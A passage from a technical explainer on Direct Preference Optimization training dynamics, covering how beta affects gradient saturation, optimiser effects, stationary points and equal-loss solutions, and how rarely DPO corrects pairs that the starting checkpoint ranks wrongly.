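| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

The rise and fall matches the prediction, but the mean margins are well below the predicted ones, which describe a single pair trained to its limit. Kruzhilov estimated the tolerance from the position of the peak and from the shape of the whole curve, and got 0.00060 and 0.00064 respectively. Both estimates come from the same sweep, so their agreement is weak evidence for the model.

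The dead zone looks doubtful. At a beta of 0.0005, the mean margin reached 16, more than at 0.2 or 0.3, where the theoretical model predicts progress. Kruzhilov suggests that random variation in the updates and finite-sample effects can still move a language model inside the dead zone. A simpler explanation is that these runs were slow, which can be checked using the speed of training on a single pair.

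### How long a margin takes

A step of gradient descent on one pair moves the weights in the direction that raises its margin fastest. To first order, the margin grows by $\eta g^2 \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The factor $g$ enters twice because it determines both the length of the step and the margin's response to it. If $g$ stays constant during training (a "frozen Jacobian"), the margin follows the equation

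$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{\eta g^2 \beta}{1 + e^{\beta m}}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1 + e^{\beta m}$ and integrating from a margin of zero gives

$$m + \frac{e^{\beta m} - 1}{\beta} = \eta g^2 \beta\, t$$

The left side grows linearly in time, so the margin grows more and more slowly. At a beta of 0.1, the left side is about 27 for a margin of 10 and 1,524 for a margin of 50, so reaching a margin of 50 takes about 56 times as long. A margin of 100 takes about 8,100 times as long as a margin of 10. Once the margin is well above $1/\beta$, each additional 6.9 units roughly doubles the training time.

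A smaller beta makes early progress slower but delays this slowdown. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 means that reaching a margin of 10 takes about 7.5 times as long, but reaching a margin of 50 takes only three quarters as long. This matters most for pairs that need a large margin before the model's ranking of the two responses changes.

The formula also accounts for the movement inside the dead zone. $g$ starts at about 250 in Kruzhilov's logs, and the learning rates over the 9,078 steps add up to about 0.91. With these figures and no tolerance, the formula gives margins of 14 and 28 at betas of 0.0005 and 0.001, compared with measured means of 16 and 28. The match may be partly luck, since the calculation assumes a constant $g$ and nearly the full length of training. But it suggests that these runs moved about as fast as their gradients implied, and that longer training or a higher learning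 rate would have taken them further.

The peak does not require a stopping threshold either. For a fixed amount of training, the formula gives the largest margin when $\beta m = 2$. With the same figures, this happens at a beta of about 0.012, roughly four times the observed value. Limited training can therefore produce the rise and fall, but the frozen-Jacobian approximation predicts the peak at the wrong beta.

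One reason is that $g$ changes. Kruzhilov's estimate rose from about 250 to between 360 and 370 during the first pass over the data, which roughly doubles $g^2$. Pairs in a batch also affect each other. If two pairs have overlapping gradients, an update for one raises the margin of the other, even when the second pair's own gradient has almost vanished. A pair in a large dataset may therefore slow down less than the formula predicts for a pair trained alone.

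### AdamW and a rescaled loss

AdamW, a common optimiser for DPO, removes most of the trouble with a small beta. It divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Beta multiplies both the update and the average, so it cancels unless the gradients are about as small as the constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that AdamW adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

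Kruzhilov estimated the beta at which this constant halves the first updates. It was about $10^{-5}$ for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, and $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, models trained with a beta of $10^{-6}$ or less stayed close to the reference, while a beta of 0.001 produced clear learning. Developers usually choose values between 0.01 and 0.2, at least about a thousand times the larger estimate, so few practical DPO runs will encounter this effect.

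AdamW doesn't help individual pairs that already have large margins, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and those pairs still contribute only a small share of it.

Kruzhilov also proposes a change to the loss, called the centred softplus:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta m}}{2}$$

This is the DPO loss divided by beta, minus a constant that makes it zero at the start. Its gradient with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at −1/2 for any beta. Under the same stopping rule, the final margin becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1/\tau - 1)$, which falls steadily as beta rises, with no dead zone or peak. The weights that minimise the loss stay the same. With SGD, the change is equivalent to dividing DPO's learning rate by beta, so a developer can get the same result by retuning the learning rate.

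The experimental results are consistent with this. Across eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 with matched learning rates, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the new loss, a difference well within the noise. Kruzhilov does not claim that the new loss produces better models.

The new loss does make the training curves easier to read. The DPO loss depends only on the product $\beta m$, so runs with different betas can have the same loss and very different margins. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with betas of 0.01 and 0.02, halving the learning rate for the second run. The validation losses ended at 0.521 and 0.522, but the KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 per token. With the centred softplus, the loss values of two such runs differed by a factor of about two.

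The run that stayed closer to the reference was also better, with a length-corrected win rate of 62.4% compared with 48.6% for the other run, judged by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Slow progress is therefore not always a problem, and a fix that moves the model further from the reference can make it worse.

Kruzhilov's paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026. Its experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters and trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a network whose original weights stay frozen. The algebra holds at any scale, but the measured values of $g$ and $\tau$ may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

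### Keeping the signal from fading

The slowdown at large margins comes from the sigmoid factor, and Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, tried to stop it from fading. They call $\sigma(-\beta m)$ the learning signal and adjust beta during training to hold it near a target. After each batch, with mean margin $\bar m$, they update beta by the rule

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\, \exp\!\big[-\kappa\,(\beta \bar m - z^*)\big]$$

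where $\kappa$ sets how fast beta reacts and $z^*$ is the desired value of $\beta \bar m$. With $z^*$ at 0.4, a typical setting, the target signal is about 0.40, compared with 0.5 at the start. The rule takes effect only after the signal has fallen below a threshold. From then on, beta stays near $z^*/\bar m$, so it would be about 0.004 for a mean margin of 100.

Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then trained them on UltraFeedback. Compared with ordinary DPO, their method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen. On Llama, they also tested fixed schedules that moved beta between the same two endpoints. These reached 19.1% to 20.3%, so lowering beta over time does not explain the whole gain.

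It is less clear that the gain comes from escaping a flat region. In the Llama run with ordinary DPO, the mean length of the gradient tripled, from 30 in the first 83 steps to 90 afterwards. The signal fell, but the reported curvature of the loss implies that it still averaged about 0.39 in the later phase, compared with 0.42 with the new method. Neither value is close to zero, and growth in $g$ more than offset the decline.

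The method also tends to shrink the marginal gradient, because it lowers beta to raise the sigmoid. At a mean margin of 60, a fixed beta of 0.01 gives a marginal gradient of about 0.0035. Lowering beta to 0.0067 restores the sigmoid to 0.40 but reduces the marginal gradient to 0.0027. Consistent with this, Qu and colleagues recorded a smaller average gradient norm for their method, at 73. AdamW cancels most of the overall difference in gradient size. A smaller beta also makes the weights on different pairs more equal, which might explain the improvement, although their experiments do not test this.

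Stronger evidence of saturation comes from large betas. Qu and colleagues started each run from the same fine-tuned Llama checkpoint, varied the initial beta and kept the learning rate fixed. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the checkpoint itself scored 6.8%.

| Initial beta | DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 19.1% |
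| 0.3 | 8.3% | 15.3% |
| 0.8 | 6.6% | 15.2% |

At a beta of 0.8, DPO did no better than the model it started from. Early saturation would explain this, but so would the intended effect of a large beta, which is to keep the model close to its reference. The two explanations are hard to separate because LSC-DPO lets beta fall, which both delays saturation and lets the model move further from its reference.

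Qu and colleagues then added a correction for signal lost early in training. It lowers $z^*$ for runs that start with a large beta, which gives them a stronger signal later. The win rate for an initial beta of 0.8 rose from 15.2% to 19.7%. How quickly the signal fades seems to matter, although some of the gain may come from the correction also letting beta fall further.

### Responses with nearly the same gradient

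Near-cancellation can slow a pair from the first step, whatever its margin and beta. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, then

$$g^2 = \|g_w\|^2 + \|g_l\|^2 - 2\,g_w \cdot g_l$$

Suppose both gradients have length 1. If they are perpendicular, $g^2$ is 2. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99, $g^2$ is 0.02 and the gradient of the loss is a tenth as long. The time to reach a margin depends on $g^2$, which is 100 times smaller, so reaching the same margin takes 100 times as many steps of plain gradient descent. Changing beta would not remove the overlap between the two gradients.

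The tabular model has no such flat region. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified classifier in which the gradient of the negative log-probability with respect to the logits is $p - y$. The term $p$ is the list of all probabilities, and $y$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the target. If each class stands for a complete response, the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt share the same $p$. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels $p$ and leaves only +1 and −1 on the two responses' logits, so $g$ is $\sqrt{2}$ at every checkpoint.

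In a language model, the same cancellation happens at the first token where the two responses differ, because the text before it is identical. The shared tokens before that point contribute nothing to the margin. After it, the contexts differ, and each token's contribution depends on the checkpoint. A token that the checkpoint already gives a probability near 1 adds very little to the gradient. If two long solutions to a mathematics problem differ in only one digit, the tokens after that digit are likely to have similar gradients in both, and most of the learning signal comes from the digit itself.

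In practice, $g$ may vary widely. In Kruzhilov's logs, the length of the initial gradient divided by beta was about 3.4 for the Mamba-2 model on the Anthropic data and 89 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. All margins were zero in both cases, so neither saturation nor beta can explain the difference. But the two runs differed in their data and in which weights they trained, as well as in their starting models. The logged values are also averages over batches, in which gradients from different pairs can cancel. A direct test would measure $g$ for the same pairs at several checkpoints of one model.

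### Why policy gradients vanish

Reinforcement learning has a flat region that depends much more directly on the starting checkpoint. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when the rewards for the model's own responses have a small standard deviation. The result also covers PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm commonly used in RLHF.

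The tabular model shows why. If $V$ is the average reward of the model's responses to a prompt, its derivative with respect to the logit of response $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - V\big)$$

The derivative for a response is small if the model rarely produces that response or if its reward is close to the average. For example, if a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of one in a million, and all other answers have a reward of 0, the derivative for the correct answer is about $10^{-6}$. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam helps little, because it normalises the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts with more varied rewards still dominate that gradient.

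DPO takes both responses from the dataset, so the model does not have to generate either. In the tabular model, the initial gradient on the chosen logit has magnitude $\beta/2$ whether the response has a probability of one half or one in a million. DPO therefore starts at its usual speed even from a checkpoint that almost never gives the correct answer, where reinforcement learning can have no signal to learn from.

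But that speed applies to log-probabilities. If DPO raises the log-probability of a response by 10, the response becomes about 22,000 times as likely. An answer that started at one in a million rises to about 2%, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to find and reinforce it. An answer that started at $10^{-40}$ reaches only about $10^{-36}$, and the model will still never produce it.

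## Local minima, saddle points and solutions of equal loss

A run that has slowed down in a flat region can still speed up again with more steps or a higher learning rate. At a stationary point, however, the gradient is exactly zero, so gradient descent stays there. A stationary point can be a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, although distant weights might give a much lower one. It can also be a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, so a small change to the weights is enough to restart training.

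Feng and colleagues suggested that DPO may have difficulty escaping saddle points. Their gradient field contains none, and neither does the loss of a tabular model. A neural network's loss can have saddle points, but the endpoint would depend on the starting checkpoint even if training could not get stuck, because many models have the same loss.

### One pair has no stationary point

On the ratio plane, the derivative of the loss with respect to $x_2$ is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)/x_2$. Every factor is positive when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive and finite, so lowering $x_2$ always lowers the loss. The interior of the plane therefore has no stationary points. The loss approaches zero as the margin grows, but reaches it only in the limit of an infinite margin.

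The requirement that probabilities sum to one doesn't cause training to get stuck either. If the chosen and rejected responses already have all the probability between them, training can't raise both, but it can still lower the loss by moving probability from the rejected response to the chosen one.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) includes a short proof of the same fact in terms of log-probabilities: the derivative of the DPO loss on a pair with respect to the trained model's log-probability gap is strictly negative at every finite value. For any model, including a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is this derivative multiplied by the gradient of the gap. The loss on a single pair is therefore stationary exactly where the gap is, so any local minimum or saddle point must come from the way the network computes the gap.

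### Tabular and log-linear models

A tabular model's gap is a difference between two logits, $z_w - z_l$, so the loss on a pair is

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-\beta (z_w - z_l - \text{reference gap})}\big)$$

The loss for each pair is a convex function of a linear expression in the logits, so it is convex in the logits, and so is the sum over many pairs. Convexity means that along the straight line between any two settings of the logits, A and B, the loss is never higher than the linear interpolation between its values at A and B. If B has a lower loss than A, moving from A towards B lowers the loss immediately, so A cannot be a local minimum or a saddle point.

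The loss is not convex in $x_1$ and $x_2$. With beta below 1, it rises more and more slowly as $x_2$ grows. But a smooth change of coordinates can only change the curvature of the loss surface, not add or remove stationary points.

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives convergence rates for the tabular case. With uniform sampling of response pairs, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. Two other sampling methods give quadratic convergence, in which each step roughly squares a small error. The paper lists the tabular assumption as a limitation.

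A log-linear model is one step closer to a network. It describes each response by a fixed list of features $\psi(x,y)$ and learns one weight per feature:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)}$$

Responses now share weights, but the gap is $\theta \cdot (\psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l))$, which is still linear in $\theta$, so the loss stays convex. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give conditions under which gradient descent on this loss converges:

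- The sets of prompts and responses are finite, and every feature vector has length at most 1.
- The true reward is linear in its own features, and some log-linear policy is optimal for the RLHF objective.
- The chosen and rejected responses in each pair have different features.
- The learning rate is of order $1/\beta^2$, and after each step the algorithm projects the weights back into a ball of fixed radius.

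The starting weights can be random. For $n$ pairs, $t$ steps and a minimiser $\theta^*$, the stated result is

$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma}^2 \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 - \frac{\beta}{n}\Big)^{t}\right)$$

The subscript $\Sigma$ means that the distance between two settings is the average squared difference between the gaps they give to the training pairs. Two quite different policies that agree on those gaps are at distance zero, so the theorem shows that the gaps converge but not that the model does. Each gradient step is a combination of the feature differences in the data, so training leaves unchanged any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all of these differences, except that the projection may shrink it.

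The proof of the convergence rate assumes that the squared length of the summed gradient is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the individual pairs' gradients. This fails when pairs' gradients point in opposite directions, so the stated rate may not hold. Convergence is probably still geometric, because the loss curves upwards in every direction that the data cover, but the rate would then depend on how the pairs' features overlap, as well as on beta and $n$.

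A convex loss also doesn't guarantee a good endpoint. The one-weight example from Gopalan and colleagues, in which DPO made the best response less likely, is a log-linear model with features 1, −1 and 0. Its loss is convex in the single weight, so every starting value leads to the same minimum. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the location of that minimum depends on the number of comparisons of each kind. If comparisons between the first and second responses dominate, DPO moves the weight in the right direction. Other proportions can move it in the wrong direction or leave it unchanged. They assume unlimited data and exact minimisation, so the failure isn't caused by the optimiser getting stuck, and a model getting worse under DPO is therefore poor evidence of a local minimum.

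### What changes in a neural network

In a neural network, the features change during training, so the convexity argument does not apply. It fails even if a developer trains only the last layer, because the softmax's normalising terms no longer cancel from the margin once the two responses diverge.

The gradient over a dataset of $n$ pairs is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_i)\,\nabla_\theta m_i$$

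Each coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_i)$ is positive, but the vectors $\nabla_\theta m_i$ can cancel. Suppose a model with one weight $\theta$ has a margin of $\theta$ on one pair and $-\theta$ on another. The total gradient is zero at $\theta = 0$, where the loss on each pair is 0.693. No other value of $\theta$ gives a lower average loss, so this is the global minimum of the loss for this model, which is too small to learn both preferences.

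Stationary points seem unlikely in large models because these models have so many weights for each preference pair. Olmo Hybrid, for example, has about 27,000. If the margin gradients of all the pairs are linearly independent, some small change of the weights would raise every margin at once. That change would lower the loss on every pair, so the gradient of the loss cannot be zero there. Contradictory labels for the same two responses break this independence, and near-duplicate prompts come close to breaking it, so having many weights doesn't rule out stationary points.

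A simple example shows what a real saddle would look like. Let the margin on a pair be the product of two weights, $m = uv$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta uv)\,v, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta uv)\,u$$

Both derivatives are zero at $u = v = 0$. Moving to (0.1, 0.1) makes the margin positive and lowers the loss, while moving to (0.1, −0.1) makes the margin negative and raises the loss, so the point is a saddle. Deep networks contain many such products because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output.

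Gradient descent rarely stays at such a point. Near the saddle, each step multiplies $u + v$ by about $1 + \eta\beta/2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and shrinks $u - v$ at the same relative rate. Gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts with $u$ exactly equal to $-v$. If $u + v$ starts at $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.1$, escape takes roughly $276/\eta$ steps. LoRA adapters are products of two matrices, and the usual initialisation sets one to zero and the other to random values. This corresponds to $u = 0$ with $v$ non-zero, where the gradient on $u$ is not zero.

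The starting checkpoint can determine whether training comes near the saddle at the origin. Let $uv$ be the model's gap, so that the margin is $uv$ minus its starting value. Training from $(u, v) = (1, 1)$ moves away from the origin from the first step. A checkpoint at (−1, 1.001) prefers the rejected response, and training has to change the sign of $u$ to correct that. With small steps, $v^2 - u^2$ stays constant, so the path crosses $u = 0$ at $v \approx 0.045$. By then $g^2$, which controls how fast the margin grows, has fallen from 2 to 0.002, and progress is about a thousand times slower than at the start. From exactly (−1, 1), training would approach the saddle and never pass it. All of these runs begin with the same loss, so the starting loss can't be used to predict which ones will slow down or stall.

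### Do real runs get trapped?

A levelling loss curve doesn't prove that a run has reached a stationary point, because the loss also levels off in flat regions. A better test would be to start several runs from one checkpoint, with the same data in different random orders, and train them until the gradient over the whole dataset is close to zero. Clearly different final losses would then suggest local minima.

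A researcher could take two runs that started from different checkpoints of the same model, mix their final weights in varying proportions, and measure the loss of each mixture. If the loss never rose along the way, the two runs would probably be in the same valley. If it rose and then fell, that would suggest a barrier between them, although a curved path might still go round it.

Few existing DPO experiments test whether different starting checkpoints lead to separate minima. Kruzhilov and Qu and colleagues varied beta from a fixed checkpoint, and Yan and colleagues varied the data, so their results cannot show this. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several DPO-style models and combine them by limiting each response's probability to what the least favourable model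 supports. The models share a starting checkpoint and train on different parts of the dataset, so disagreement between them provides little evidence about the effect of the starting point.

The starting checkpoint is unlikely to be a stationary point, since Kruzhilov recorded clearly non-zero gradients at the first logged step. It is not known whether runs pass near saddle points later.

### Equal loss, different models

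The DPO loss depends only on differences between log-probabilities for the pairs in the data. Suppose a tabular model has three possible responses to a prompt: the chosen one, the rejected one and one that never appears in the data. Checkpoint A gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and checkpoint B gives them 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. Each checkpoint serves as its own reference. Gradient descent raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected one by equal amounts. When both have moved by 1.5, the probabilities are as follows.

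| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A after DPO | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| B after DPO | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Both runs have reached a margin of 3, which gives a loss of 0.554 when beta is 0.1. Yet the first model now gives the chosen response 61% of the time and the second only 9%. More training would not make their losses differ, because the two runs have the same loss and the same gradient with respect to the margin at every step.

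Each checkpoint supplies both the initial weights and the reference model, but the initial weights account for the whole difference. In both checkpoints, the rejected response is 1.5 times as likely as the chosen one, and the loss uses nothing else from the reference. A run that starts from A with B as its reference therefore follows the same path as it did with A as its reference, and ends at 0.61, 0.05 and 0.34.

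The RLHF objective from which DPO is derived has the same optimum wherever training starts. For example, if the rewards of the chosen, rejected and other responses are 0.15, −0.15 and 0, and B is the reference, the optimal probabilities are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.91. The objective's KL penalty covers every response, while the DPO loss uses only the difference between the reference log-probabilities of the two responses in each pair. When DPO starts from its own reference model, the initial weights supply the missing information about all the other responses, but when it starts elsewhere, nothing in the loss pulls the probabilities of those responses back towards the reference.

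Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state the general result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any policy obtained by multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor and distributing the remaining probability among the unseen responses in any way. They describe the unseen responses as a "flat plateau" that makes optimisation hard. The loss is constant in those directions, but training can still lower it in others. The difficulty is that a low loss leaves most of the model's behaviour undetermined.

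Kim and colleagues also state that a gradient step does not change the probability of a response outside the data, which is only approximately true in a softmax model. In the example, renormalisation alone lowered the probability of the other response from 0.50 to 0.34. In their experiment with a language model, one step on a single pair also made a response similar in meaning to the chosen one noticeably more likely. Shared weights therefore help determine which equal-loss solution a network reaches.

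Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, reach the same conclusion by noting that the loss places only one constraint on two probabilities. Their example uses soft labels, which set the target probability of preferring the chosen response to 10/11 and so make the ideal margin finite. If beta is 1 and the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, the loss is lowest whenever the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02, both higher than the reference values, meet that condition, and so do 0.002 and 0.0001, both lower.

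To choose between these solutions, Asadi and colleagues add a penalty that keeps a combined measure of the two probabilities, such as the sum of their logarithms, at its reference value. If that sum matched its reference value exactly, the example would have only one solution, at about 0.063 and 0.0032. The endpoint for the pair would then depend on the reference model instead of the initial weights. The penalty still doesn't determine how the model divides the remaining probability among unseen responses. Asadi and colleagues report better results than ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

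For long responses, the penalty matters mainly in networks, where shared weights can push both probabilities the same way.

### When the solution is unique

With enough comparisons, the freedom disappears. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, consider a tabular model with $K$ responses to one prompt. Each comparison draws two responses independently from a sampling distribution $\mu$, and response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$. Write $r_i$ for the implicit reward of response $i$. If every reward $r_i$ moves in the direction $v_i$, the curvature of the loss is

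$$\sum_{i<j} \mu_i\, \mu_j\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\,\sigma(r_j - r_i)\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

If $\mu$ has full support, meaning it gives every response a positive probability, this sum is zero only when all the $v_i$ are equal. Adding the same constant to every implicit reward doesn't change the policy, because the softmax cancels it. The loss curves strictly upwards in every other direction, so at most one policy minimises it. That policy depends on the reference model but not on the initial weights.

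At the minimum, the model correctly predicts each response's average win rate against the sampled opponents. Chen and colleagues also prove that the solution depends on $\mu$ unless the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Human preferences rarely do, so responses from different sources can produce different policies even with unlimited data and full support.

The solution can be unique without full support. The curvature formula contains one squared term for each pair compared in the data, so it is enough for the comparisons to link all the responses in a chain. Comparing the first response with the second and the second with the third determines the probabilities of all three. In the three-response example, the other response is never compared with anything, so the loss stays flat in one direction.

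Real preference data are far from meeting either condition. A typical dataset compares only two of the possible responses to each prompt. A tabular model would learn one difference for each prompt and nothing about the other responses. A network generalises beyond those pairs in a way that depends on its weights, and therefore on the starting checkpoint.

Even where the responses are all linked, the loss may have no minimum at any finite margin. Strict convexity allows at most one minimum but doesn't guarantee one. For example, $e^{-x}$ is strictly convex but keeps decreasing as $x$ grows. A finite solution requires wins in both directions. If people compare the same two responses 100 times and the first wins 88 times, the best margin at a beta of 0.1 is about 20. Datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so the preferred response has won every time and the best margin is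 infinite.

The theoretical papers avoid this by assumption. Nika and colleagues keep the weights inside a ball, and Barla and colleagues analyse only policies whose implicit reward differences stay within a fixed bound. An ordinary DPO run has no such limit, so its learning-rate schedule and number of steps determine where it stops on its path from the starting checkpoint.

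## Pairs that the starting checkpoint ranks wrongly

The stopping point of a run matters most for pairs in which the starting checkpoint gives the rejected response the higher probability. DPO can greatly reduce the loss on such a pair without changing which response the model ranks higher, because the loss measures improvement over the reference model. In an ordinary run the starting checkpoint is the reference model, so the more strongly it favours the rejected response, the lower the loss must go before the ranking flips.

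### The loss at which a ranking changes

Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by $c$, so the reference gap is $-c$. The trained model's gap is then $m - c$, which is positive only when the margin $m$ exceeds $c$. The loss falls as the margin grows, so

$$\text{correct ranking} \iff m > c \iff \mathcal{L} < \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\beta c}\big)$$

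In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove this condition and use it to identify hard pairs before training. The table shows the loss at which the ranking changes and the marginal gradient at that point, as a share of its starting value.

| $c$ | Loss, beta 0.1 | Gradient left | Loss, beta 0.01 | Gradient left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
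| 10 | 0.313 | 54% | 0.644 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 24% | 0.598 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 1.3% | 0.474 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.01% | 0.313 | 54% |

Gaps of this size arise easily. For two 200-token responses, an average log-probability difference of 0.1 per token gives a gap of 20. If beta is 0.1 and training lowers the loss on that pair from 0.693 to 0.2, the margin of about 15 closes only part of that gap, and the model still makes the rejected response about 140 times as likely as the chosen one.

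The same formula applies to pairs that the checkpoint ranks correctly, for which $c$ is negative. With a reference gap of +20, the ranking stays correct until the loss rises above 2.13. Knowing that the loss is low or high is therefore not enough to tell whether a pair is ranked correctly.

A pair can also remain wrongly ranked after training is complete. When 88% of people prefer the chosen response and beta is 0.1, the optimal margin is only about 20, so a model that starts with a reference gap of −30 would still rank that pair wrongly at the exact optimum. With a single label per pair, the margin has no such limit, and enough training would change the ranking if the model is sufficiently flexible.

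Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss that is zero at a fixed target margin and rises on both sides of it, so training does not push the margin past the target. Chen and colleagues point out that if $c$ is larger than the target, the model ranks a pair wrongly when its loss is zero.

### How many pairs start in the wrong order

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues measured it for open models ranging from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, on 1,000 examples sampled from each of six preference datasets. The table shows how it changes through SFT and DPO for two model families, on the test split of the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data and on AlpacaFarm, a validation set in which several people judged each pair. The per-token columns compare average log-probabilities instead of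 totals.

| Model | Anthropic: whole response | Anthropic: per token | AlpacaFarm: whole response | AlpacaFarm: per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 45.8% | 52.9% | 40.6% | 53.2% |
| Zephyr 7B, after SFT | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained | 46.3% | 52.1% | 42.1% | 53.0% |
| Tulu 2 7B, after SFT | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
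| Tulu 2 7B, after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |

With 1,000 examples, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so most of the differences within a column could be noise. GPT-2, a far weaker model, scored 46.0% on the same Anthropic pairs. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen responses and found no significant rise in accuracy. They find this unsurprising because SFT on chosen responses gives the model no information about which of two responses is better.

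The models did much better on a synthetic instruction dataset, where whole-response accuracy ranged from 66% for GPT-2 to 80% for Zephyr after DPO. There too, SFT added little to the pretrained model's accuracy. If better SFT improves the result of DPO, it probably does so without correcting many rankings beforehand.

Much of the error comes from length, because people and AI judges tend to choose the longer response, which usually has the lower total log-probability. On the test split of Stanford Human Preferences, which takes its comparisons from Reddit votes, the models ranked 23% to 25% of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 41% to 45% by average log-probability per token. Averaging removes most of the length effect, but it also changes what the accuracy measures, because a model generates text from its unadjusted probabilities.

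### How often DPO corrects them

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic data with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. Most of the fall in loss came with larger margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had begun to rise. Poor generalisation does not explain the uncorrected pairs, because the model had trained on them.

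In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found similar results on held-out pairs after training the SFT versions of Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B on UltraFeedback. At a beta of 0.1, ranking accuracy rose from 43.5% to 49.5% for Mistral and from 43.9% to 46.2% for Tulu. For Mistral, training corrected a net one in nine or so of the wrongly ranked pairs. But Mistral's margin over its reference was positive on 71.8% of the pairs, so on at least 22% of them it had shifted towards the chosen response while still favouring the rejected one.

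Lowering beta to 0.005 raised accuracy to 70.4% for Mistral and 68.0% for Tulu. The flip condition predicts this increase, since a small beta lets the margin grow much further before the gradient fades.

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an SFT version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. After DPO, the model ranked 55.9% of the evaluation pairs correctly. This is higher than Liu and colleagues' results at a beta of 0.1 but well below those at 0.005, though the models and settings differ.

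Chen and colleagues also compared existing models with an ideal one that minimises the loss exactly, using the AlpacaFarm votes to estimate how many people prefer each response. For Zephyr, they estimated an ideal ranking accuracy of 90% to 100%, depending on beta, against 42% for the real model. The size of that difference is doubtful. At their largest beta, 10, a unanimous vote, counted as about 99.9% agreement, adds only 0.7 to the reference gap. Reaching 90% would then require nearly half of all pairs to have reference gaps between −0.7 and 0, which seems very unlikely for whole responses. The real models' low accuracy does not depend on this calculation.

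### Clipping or updating the reference

The gap of a wrongly ranked pair has to rise from $-c$ to zero. The initial weights determine that distance, and the reference gap determines how strong the marginal gradient is along the way. In ordinary DPO, the same checkpoint provides both the initial weights and the reference, so the pairs that start furthest from a correct ranking also have the weakest gradient as they approach it. Several methods change the reference but keep the same initial weights.

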